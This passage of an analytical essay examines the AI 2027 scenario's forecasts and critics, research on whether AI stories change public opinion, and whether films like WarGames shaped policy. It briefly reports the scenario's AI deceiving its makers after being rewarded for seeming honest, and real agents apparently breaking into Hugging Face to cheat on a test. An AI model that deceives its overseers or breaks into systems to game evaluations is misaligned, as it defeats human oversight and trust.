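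Vice President JD Vance also read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which makes him the most senior politician known to have done so. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced Kokotajlo to *New York Times* readers and listeners in May 2025. One of his opening questions drew on fiction, asking when Skynet, the AI in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, would be fully operational.

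### What critics objected to

In the most detailed complaint among the comments on *Retrospective and Learnings*, a commenter argues that the video left out important doubts. They say *AI 2027* relies heavily on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can handle, and cite a critic, Witkin, who thinks those measurements contain too many errors to support any conclusion. They also object that the video implies most experts agree with the scenario. In a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale up to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.

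The survey is a fair objection to any suggestion of consensus, but it doesn't contradict the plot, because OpenBrain doesn't rely only on scaling up existing approaches. In March 2027 its AIs discover new ways of thinking and learning, and the rest of the story depends on those discoveries. The METR objection is stronger. Kokotajlo and colleagues allowed for a gap between METR's tasks and real work, but they had to estimate its size. Eight months after publication, they also corrected a mistake in the graph of their predicted trend.

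Another critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the video doesn't make an argument, and the scenario's main text largely doesn't either. It shows Agent-4 deceiving its makers because training rewarded it for seeming honest, but the reasons for expecting this are in the boxes and supporting papers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended *AI 2027*, writing that nobody has a crystal ball but that this kind of work can help people notice important questions.

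### Two-thirds of the predicted speed

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each measure had moved relative to the predicted pace. Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Predicted in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
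| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other top companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which gave them some freedom in how to do it. A plain average of all the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median gives 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do with it. They published the spreadsheet, but a reader pointed out that they had described the leading company's advantage as 0 to 2 months without naming the company, which makes that grade hard to check.

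Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the low score. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's problems, more than a quarter of the total. At least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. They make up about 16% of the whole test, so 85% may have been close to the highest score anyone could have earned honestly.

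The forecasting error that matters most to the plot of *AI 2027* is in the research multiplier, the amount by which AI speeds up research. After the scenario came out, METR published a controlled trial in which programmers took longer to do their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it hadn't known about this study and had started from too high an estimate. Its revised figures put the speedup at the end of 2025 at about the level it had originally estimated for the start of that year. All the scenario's events in 2027 depend on this multiplier rising steeply, and it is one of the hardest numbers to measure.

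In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this process would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The project's later estimates of the pace are higher, at about 75% and 70 to 90%. At 80%, simple rescaling would have the process run from mid-2027 to the autumn of 2028.

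OpenAI's reported revenue is higher than the scenario's 2026 figure for the leading company, but its valuation is lower. The scenario has that company earning at a rate of $55 billion a year, with a value of $2.5 trillion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). The company was seeking investment at a value of about $1.4 trillion, as Reuters reported from Bloomberg in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026).

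The prediction about coding tasks has become difficult to check. On the project's central version of the *AI 2027* path, by the end of 2026 an AI should succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person 120 hours, or about three working weeks. METR publishes the best-known measure of this ability, but it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its present set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

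The plot is even harder to grade. In *AI 2027*, an AI first works against its makers in September 2027. It stays in its data centre because it would gain nothing by escaping, and the evidence against it is so subtle that executives can explain it away. In July 2026, 14 months before that date, agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. The break-in was far less subtle, and the two companies involved disclosed it themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues were right to expect AIs that cheat for higher scores, but they expected the serious trouble to be less obvious.

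### The price of a date

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet starts a nuclear war on 29 August 1997. The real date passed without one, but this didn't hurt the film's reputation because audiences hadn't taken the date as a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted people to take the dates in their scenario seriously, so a wrong date hurts their credibility more.

The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but thought it more likely than not that it would arrive later. Both can be true because the possible dates stretch far into the future. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, then 2027 is the most likely year by far, yet the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2030. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the team added a note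 to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings, and two months later the AI Futures Project published a post correcting them. By then Kokotajlo expected coding to be fully automated in 2029, and Lifland in the early 2030s.

The sequel, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and may add to the confusion. It proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is not a prediction, but anyone who sees only the two titles could easily conclude that the same people had pushed their forecast back by 13 years.

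*FP! Week In Review #41*, from the sceptical newsletter Faster, Please!, argues against the sequel that if serious speculation rests on one absurd premise, readers may reasonably treat all of it as absurd. That is fair for a plan that can't work without an agreement between Washington and Beijing. It is less fair to *AI 2027*, where the central danger is that a company can't distinguish an honest AI from one that has learned to look honest. If that danger is real, it would still be real in 2035, though the company would have had eight more years to prepare for it.

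## Do these stories change what people believe?

More than ten million views of a video about *AI 2027* show that people will watch a story about AI, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Asking people directly, as Bode and colleagues did, doesn't settle the question either. A better method is to compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, which reveals differences but not their cause. Another is to decide at random who sees a story, which can establish a cause, though usually for one story and a short time.

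### How a story might persuade

One explanation for why stories change beliefs is that they absorb people. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption "transportation", because absorbed readers feel as if they have left the room and entered the story. They have little attention left for arguing with the author. Researchers measure absorption by asking how far people agree with sentences such as "The narrative affected me emotionally". If this explanation is right, a gripping film should change more minds than a dull one that makes the same claims, even when the audience knows that both are fiction.

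Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed, holds that people who watch a great deal of television gradually come to see the world as television shows it. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres. On this view, years of watching similar machines misbehave affect beliefs much more than any one film does, so an experiment with a single film would miss most of the effect.

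Stories also supply examples. People judge an unfamiliar subject by whatever comes to mind, and an idea comes to mind more easily if they have encountered it often or recently. When a pollster asks about military robots, someone who has never seen one may think of the Terminator. The political scientists Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave say fiction gives people "synthetic experiences", which are something like experience of events they have never lived through.

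Readers even pick up factual claims from fiction. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read a story and then used its claims, true or false, to answer quiz questions about the real world. People did this less when the story was set in a fantastic world than in an ordinary one. If the same holds for AI, a film about time-travelling robots should teach viewers less than one about a recognisable command post.

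### What science fiction viewers think of AI

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later, which gives better evidence than a single survey. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology, and whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI. The researchers combined the three answers about AI into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

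Science fiction viewing by itself barely predicted that score. After the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and other differences, fans and non-viewers did not clearly differ in their support for AI in March or in how their views changed by the autumn.

Respondents to the survey also gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought of "artificial intelligence", and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Among them, 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, 15 named *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith, and 10 named HAL or *2001*. The share was far larger than in the 2019 British survey, in which hardly anyone mentioned fiction. The British respondents were asked to describe AI to a friend, which is more likely to prompt a definition than a film title, so the wording may explain much of the gap.

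Thirteen per cent of the Americans described AI as a danger, for example by mentioning lost jobs, surveillance or a takeover, and 9% described it as a form of progress. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 stories about AI from leading American newspapers and broadcasters in 2020 and found the reverse, with 55% presenting it as progress and 33% as dangerous or out of control.

The survey gives little support to the idea that Hollywood explains the public's gloomier view of AI. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name a film, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who named a film were no more opposed to AI than people who didn't. Films seem to have influenced how some respondents picture AI, but not their opinion of it.

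Differences did appear when the researchers combined viewing with other habits. In their model, among people who followed technology news nearly every day, support for AI was 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who rarely followed technology news, the two groups scored almost the same. But regular viewers who often talked about technology scored lower (1.77) than those who rarely did (2.65).

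Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news coverage reminded fans of the friendly machines and made the menacing ones look far-fetched. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because a murderous computer is more interesting to talk about than a helpful one. Both ideas are plausible, but the survey had no questions about which films people had seen or what they said about them, so it can't test either.

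Many people who follow technology news presumably talk about it too, and for them the two patterns work in opposite directions. The study's coefficients suggest that the patterns roughly cancel out for someone who does both nearly every day. The researchers warn against overinterpreting these combinations, which together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's support.

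For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues held focus groups and surveyed Americans online, receiving 1,222 responses. They described public knowledge of AI as "patchy" and found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment matched, to some extent, their beliefs about AI in reality. Films may shape those beliefs, or people who already think AI is dangerous may remember hostile machines such as HAL and forget helpful ones such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

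### Does the phrase "killer robot" frighten people?

Critics accuse opponents of autonomous weapons, who call them "killer robots", of using Hollywood to scare the public. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on these weapons, takes the influence of fiction seriously. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, he wonders whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

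Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, tested the accusation by changing the words in a survey. As she reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, she asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". The two groups' answers differed by less than the survey's margin of error, and nearly 40% of all respondents strongly opposed the weapons. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had.

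She and Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

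Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Opposition was stronger when the film questions came first, but only among the most devoted viewers.

Young and Carpenter's experiment suggests that a reminder strengthens opposition among people who have already seen many of these films. It doesn't show that the films made those people opposed in the first place, because Young and Carpenter randomized only the reminder, and fans may differ from other people in age, politics or temperament. An effect that appears in one small group but not in the full sample is also more likely to be a fluke.

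The lack of an effect on everyone else is also hard to interpret. Most Americans have known about the Terminator for decades, and many people in the group without a reminder may therefore have been thinking of it anyway. If cultivation theory is right, the *Terminator* films have influenced even people who never saw them, through jokes, headlines and conversation, and comparing Americans with other Americans would miss most of that influence. Scharre asks about a world without the films, and a survey can't sample people from that world.

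Carpenter and Young also asked people to explain their views. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the weapons themselves worry people, though it doesn't rule out an influence from films.

Young and Carpenter's result for heavy viewers need not conflict with Brewer and colleagues' finding that science fiction viewing had no overall link with support for AI, because the two teams asked about different things. Brewer's team asked people for their views on AI in general and how often they watched science fiction, which includes stories about friendly robots. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons that select their own targets and went through a list of particular titles. A *Star Trek* fan could support more funding for AI research and still object to anything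 resembling the Terminator.

Arguments appear to move opinion about autonomous weapons more than frightening names do. In Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support rises when a question presents the weapons as more necessary. In a thesis on how the media present AI, Obozintsev found that describing AI as progress or as a threat had few detectable effects on participants' opinions of it, although their written answers drew on the threatening computers and killer robots of popular entertainment.

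### Eighty-nine minutes with a friendly robot

Appel and colleagues had people watch a whole film instead of giving them a list of titles, which is a poor substitute. They recruited 56 people in their late teens, twenties and early thirties from social science classes and showed them the films in small groups. They randomly assigned 29 to *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about three journalists and a man who says he has invented a time machine. Both films are set roughly in the present and last about an hour and a half, but only the first has a robot.

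Afterwards the participants rated how clear an idea they had of what robots could do for elderly people. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored one point higher on a five-point scale. When the researchers asked again online about 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points, a more lasting effect from one viewing than most media studies have found.

It didn't make people noticeably more willing to use such a robot. The two groups' willingness differed by 0.16 points after the film and 0.12 points two weeks later, and either gap could easily be due to chance.

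Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect effect. People who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of such robots, people with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their principles, and people who felt that way were more willing to use one. Only the first link was tested experimentally. The others are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, and people who like robots may answer all such questions favourably. The researchers also suggest that a clear idea of a robot carer could put some people off, which would explain why overall willingness hardly changed. The study had so few participants that it may also have missed a modest effect.

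Some of the questions were easy for anyone who had just seen the film. One asked whether participants could name several chores that a robot might do for an old person, and the 89-minute film had shown a robot doing them. A larger problem is that the researchers measured how clear people's ideas were, not how accurate they were, and a film could leave an equally clear and lasting idea of a robot that nobody can build.

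In this experiment, audiences found the two films about equally absorbing, and how absorbed a person was made no difference to the results. But Appel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that suggests stories have an advantage over information. People who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did.

*Robot and Frank* is a friendly film, and the researchers acknowledge that one about a dangerous machine might have had a less favourable effect. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) studied darker fiction, though not specifically about AI. Across three experiments, they found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence that it reduced trust in politics or confidence that ordinary people can influence politics, as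 people usually expect such stories to do.

Most AI researchers have not looked for this kind of influence. A story may change what people think it is right to do about a danger without changing their estimate of the danger itself. That matters for uprising stories such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, whose heroes are armed rebels. However, the oppressor in dystopian fiction is often a government, and the genre's effect may not carry over to stories in which the oppressor is a machine. People who find violence easier to justify in a questionnaire also won't necessarily commit it.

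### Warnings without a plot

Much of the public argument about AI stories is about whether they distract people from more important issues. Several experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complain that popular stories draw attention away from what the technology can do today, and that talk of superintelligence may crowd out more pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, but they used news headlines rather than fiction.

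Researchers ran three online experiments in the United States in 2024, the second of which also ran in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

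The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are small changes, but people read only five headlines. They still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

The second experiment came close to showing the distraction that critics fear. After the catastrophic headlines, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons, this result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051. When they asked the same question in the larger third experiment, the rating went up by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

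The paper's title is therefore more definite than its results, which show no consistent sign of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Even a firm result of this kind would apply only to individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that institutions could still be distracted when citizens aren't. A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a parliament that adds a hearing on one subject may have to drop a hearing on another. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from documented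 harms.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects how people see it. They analysed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read neutral articles in either a humanlike or a plainer version. The wording had little or no immediate effect on their views of AI. This counts in favour of films that give machines faces, although an actor is much more vivid than the wording of an article.

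The study also had a "Doomsday" group, whose 97 members read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all. Afterwards the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had shifted than if it hadn't, a ratio known as the Bayes factor.

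The same readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but this result is less reliable. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the second set may have led to more pessimistic answers. The result on AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because they asked the same question both times. But they compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers, and some people may have guessed what the articles were meant to do and answered accordingly.

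Readers came to think worse of AI, but their views about who is responsible when it causes harm and whether it will replace human workers hardly changed. The evidence on loss of control, the subject most relevant to uprising stories, was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after the reading. The Doomsday readers used more humanlike language for the chatbot afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong but give a Bayes factor of only 2.671, and they describe a slightly larger figure elsewhere in the same analysis as weak. The 2.671 may be a misprint for 2,671, but if it is correct, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

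The views of a live audience can shift further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from an event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains Sable's story. Attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

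Only 89 people answered both surveys. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and were already far more worried than the general public. The event combined a talk, a discussion between two sides and questions from the audience, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from a story rather than argument. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the same people's views would have changed after a different talk.

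Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

According to the paper, warnings of extinction are ineffective because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and see no connection between the warning and their own lives. This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who found that such warnings raise concern, because a message can convince someone that a danger is real without giving them any idea what to do about it.

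The test used messages, so it provides little evidence about whether a story would do better. Stories might help with the third problem, since a character with a job and children gives the audience someone to identify with, but they could easily make the first problem worse. The Centre for Future Generations is also trying to create public pressure for regulation, which is a different aim from helping people judge a risk accurately, since the message that mobilises the most people may not be about the most serious danger.

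### Why the results differ

These researchers all studied "stories" or "narratives" in some sense, but the material ranged from a two-word label to an evening's discussion.

| What people saw | Who took part | What changed | What showed no clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" instead of "autonomous weapons" | 1,000 Americans in each of two surveys | Nothing | Opposition to the weapons |
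| Questions about films they had seen | 1,000 Americans | Heavy viewers' opposition to the weapons | Opposition across the whole sample |
| Five headlines about catastrophe | 10,800 people, including the comparison groups | AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe | Concern about present harms |
| Excerpts from three articles about catastrophe | 97 Americans | Opinion of AI's effect on society | Views on responsibility and on jobs |
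| An 89-minute film about a friendly robot | 29 people, against 27 who saw another film | How clearly they could picture such robots | Willingness to use one |
| A talk and a two-sided discussion | 89 people at Harvard | Estimated chance of catastrophe | The estimates of four in five self-described experts |

Longer material generally had more effect, but length doesn't fully explain the difference. An article or a film can give people information they hadn't considered, whereas a label like "killer robot" is only a vivid name for something already described in the rest of the question. Hou and colleagues found the same contrast within one study, where the content of a text mattered far more than its wording.

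The effect also depends on the audience. The Harvard event influenced newcomers most, while the film reminder in Young and Carpenter's experiment influenced only devoted fans. This is probably because the event gave people new arguments, which have the most effect on those who haven't heard them. A reminder only brings back what people already know, so it probably has more effect on fans because they have more to remember.

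Researchers also measured different things. Mental pictures and associations changed easily, and in Appel and colleagues' experiment they lasted. General feelings about AI changed after a session of reading. Decisions about what to do, such as whether to use a robot or oppose a weapon, changed much less. Someone who reads that a film "had an effect" needs to know which of these the researchers measured. *The Terminator* could be the first thing millions of people think of when they hear about AI and still have little influence on how they would vote.

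The timing of the questions is another weakness. Appel and colleagues went back to their participants after two weeks, but Hou and colleagues measured opinion within a single session, and Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up. An opinion that shifts after half an hour of alarming articles may shift back within days, or it may grow stronger as people forget where they got the idea. Neither possibility can be ruled out for the fears that most concern people who write about AI risk.

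Stories about AI uprisings are the best known, but there is the least direct evidence about their effects. Appel and colleagues showed a complete film, but it was a gentle story about a household robot. Young and Carpenter asked about killer-robot films without showing any. Hoes and Gilardi used warnings about catastrophe that had no characters or plot, as did Hou and colleagues. A direct test would show some people *The Terminator* or *Colossus*, show others an equally tense film without AI, and ask both groups about AI risk several weeks later. It would work best with people too young to have seen either film, though most of them would still be familiar with the Terminator character.

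### Do audiences come away understanding machine speed?

Brewer and colleagues, Appel and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Hoes and Gilardi don't list understanding of machine speed among their measures. The closest item was a statement in Hou and colleagues' survey that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, but someone could agree with that without having any idea how fast a machine acts. The Centre for Future Generations' point about exponential growth concerns AI's progress from year to year, not the speed of its decisions.

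The case for the flashing screens in *WarGames* or for Magyar's film of a railway platform therefore rests on impressions, including Critch's own. Researchers could test it by adapting Appel and colleagues' method, which asked people how clear their ideas were, to ask questions about speed that have right answers. One group could watch a slow-motion reconstruction of the 14 seconds near the bottom of the flash crash while another watched it in real time. Two weeks later, researchers could ask both groups how long a trader had to notice the problem and act. The answers would show whether slow motion misleads people about the time available, even if it helps them understand what the trading programs did.

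## Have these stories changed what governments and armed forces do?

A story can change policy without changing public opinion if it reaches someone with enough power. The best-known example is *WarGames*. Fifteen months after President Reagan asked his military leaders about the film, he signed a directive on computer security. But showing that the film caused the directive requires tracing the steps between them and asking whether the government would have acted anyway.

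The evidence that a story changed what a government or armed force did is good if records or witnesses connect the story to a particular decision. It is fair if they show only that the story affected the decision-maker, and poor if they show only that the decision-maker saw it.

### *WarGames* and the computer directive

*WarGames* reached Reagan quickly because one of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, knew him. In MEL Magazine's *How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker recalls that his parents had often invited the Reagans to dinner and that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Four days later he described the plot to a group of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like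 that could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), describes what happened next. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham became the main author of National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive put the NSA in charge of protecting government computers and gave it a role in protecting private ones. Congress later took much of that power away because members didn't want a spy agency supervising civilian computers.

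Government papers support part of this account. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive, includes a covering note dated 7 September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The note highlights one change, the addition of computers, which greatly widened the directive's scope.

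That timing roughly fits the idea that Reagan's question prompted the work. But neither the draft nor the note mentions the film, and officials might have updated a six-year-old policy without it. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), instead attributes the change to advances in microelectronics that were erasing the distinction between telephone systems and computers, and to foreign governments already exploiting both.

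Walter Parkes, Lasker's co-writer, learned of the connection only when Kaplan interviewed him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*. The film's makers therefore didn't invent it as publicity. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that it was one of the big surprises of his research. Because the connection was discovered so late, parts of the story rest on what people remembered three decades afterwards. There is still good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question and that the question helped to produce the directive, but nobody has shown that the directive would not have been issued without the film.

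*WarGames* also had some influence on Congress. A 1983 hearing on computer security opened with a clip in which the hero breaks into his school's computer to change a grade. Representative Dan Glickman said he'd heard the sequence was "quite realistic", according to Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* links the film to an anti-hacking law that grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law on the subject.

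But Congress also had real hackers to worry about. On 26 September 1983, a House committee heard from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group that had been breaking into computers around the country. BRG's *Nervous System* describes him as a fan of *WarGames*. A security manager whose defences he had got past sat beside him. The film helped members of Congress picture the crime, but Patrick's testimony alone would have given them a reason to legislate.

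The government did much less about the other warning in *WarGames*, which concerned machine speed. The published text of the directive deals with spies and intruders and does not mention this warning. Lasker says that General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, liked the script because it argued for keeping people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. Hartinger told the writers that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take people out so that everything could move faster. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that the film led both superpowers to involve more people in nuclear decisions, but he offered no evidence.

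### What Reagan wrote about *The Day After*

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, has no AI in it, but people often cite it as proof that a film can change a president's mind. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, and about half the country watched. Reagan had already seen it at Camp David, and wrote in his diary on 10 October that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*).

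Accounts of the film's influence often leave out the conclusion Reagan wrote a few lines later in his diary, that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. This was already his policy. In a second entry on the film, from 18 November, he called it anti-nuclear propaganda and wrote that his administration would take it over as an argument for carrying on as before. Gizmodo points to this entry and argues that Reagan thought the film supported his tough approach to the Soviet Union.

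His staff had been working on how to do that. The Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022), a folder of White House papers, contains a 3 November memo from Kevin Hopkins, who ran the Office of Policy Information. Hopkins had seen the film the day before and found it powerful. He wanted to limit the damage it might do, or use it to promote the administration's aims. He proposed that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the broadcast, because a speech earlier in the week might increase the film's audience.

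Hopkins's draft of the speech presented the film as an argument for arms talks, a strong deterrent and research into missile defence, all of which Reagan already supported. It rejected the nuclear freeze, a popular proposal for both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. In a draft newspaper article, Hopkins advised other conservatives not to attack ABC or quibble about the film's weak dialogue. He also rewrote the plot so that an American freeze encouraged the Soviet Union to start the war. "The script could have been written just as credibly this way," he added. Johnson's fictional wars over Taiwan are open to the same objection, that a different plot could have been just as credible.

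These papers show that a film can affect officials without changing their policy. Hopkins did concede in writing, though, that the film had settled that no one could win a nuclear war. Some members of the administration had argued that such a war could be won.

Reagan's tone towards the Soviet Union became more conciliatory in early 1984, a change that some historians call the Reagan reversal. David Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, attributes it to the events of the previous autumn, including the film. Other events were frightening in themselves, as Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. Reagan's generals also briefed him on what a nuclear war would involve, and he noticed that parts of the briefing resembled the film.

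Craig's book argues that *The Day After* helped end the Cold War, but some of his own evidence suggests the film was less important. He says Reagan had privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along, so the film can't have converted him to that aim. The administration also went ahead with stationing new missiles in Europe after the broadcast. In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), Craig says the film shifted public opinion only slightly, because most people already favoured disarmament.

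Other historians disagree about whether Reagan's policy changed and why. Beth Fischer, who wrote a book on the reversal, considered whether he had softened because of the 1984 election or because his advisers had taken control of policy, but concluded that he led the change himself after the airliner, the film and the briefing. A reviewer in the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* refers to the "alleged" policy change, which casts doubt on whether there was one. A contributor to The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* thinks it is an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, but accepts that it was one factor among many.

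Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with the Reagans at Camp David, told MEL Magazine that films did not influence Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed his views long before. Weinberg was loyal to Reagan and may not have wanted to portray him as taking his policy from television. But he also said that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's wish to remove the nuclear threat, which is a kind of influence.

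The evidence that *The Day After* influenced Reagan is fair. His diary is a better record of his feelings than anyone's later memories. It shows that the film upset him, but not that it changed a decision. Historians are unlikely to be able to separate the effects of the airliner, the briefing and the film, because all three came within three months.

### What Biden's aide said about *Mission: Impossible*

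Before President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

Reed was saying the film added to a concern Biden probably already had. He didn't say it led to the order, and the rest of the article makes that unlikely. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had his cabinet. Biden had met campaigners in San Francisco in June, before the film opened in July. Reed also described the real demonstrations that had alarmed Biden, including fake pictures of Biden and his dog, and software that could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording.

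The order's contents fit those demonstrations better than they fit the film's plot. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and officials to write guidance on labelling AI-generated material. The Entity does fake voices in the film, which may have made that danger more vivid to Biden, but he had already heard a voice faked by real AI. The evidence that the film explains the order is poor. The evidence that *AI 2027* has influenced policy is no better. Vice President Vance has read it, but nobody has traced a decision to it.

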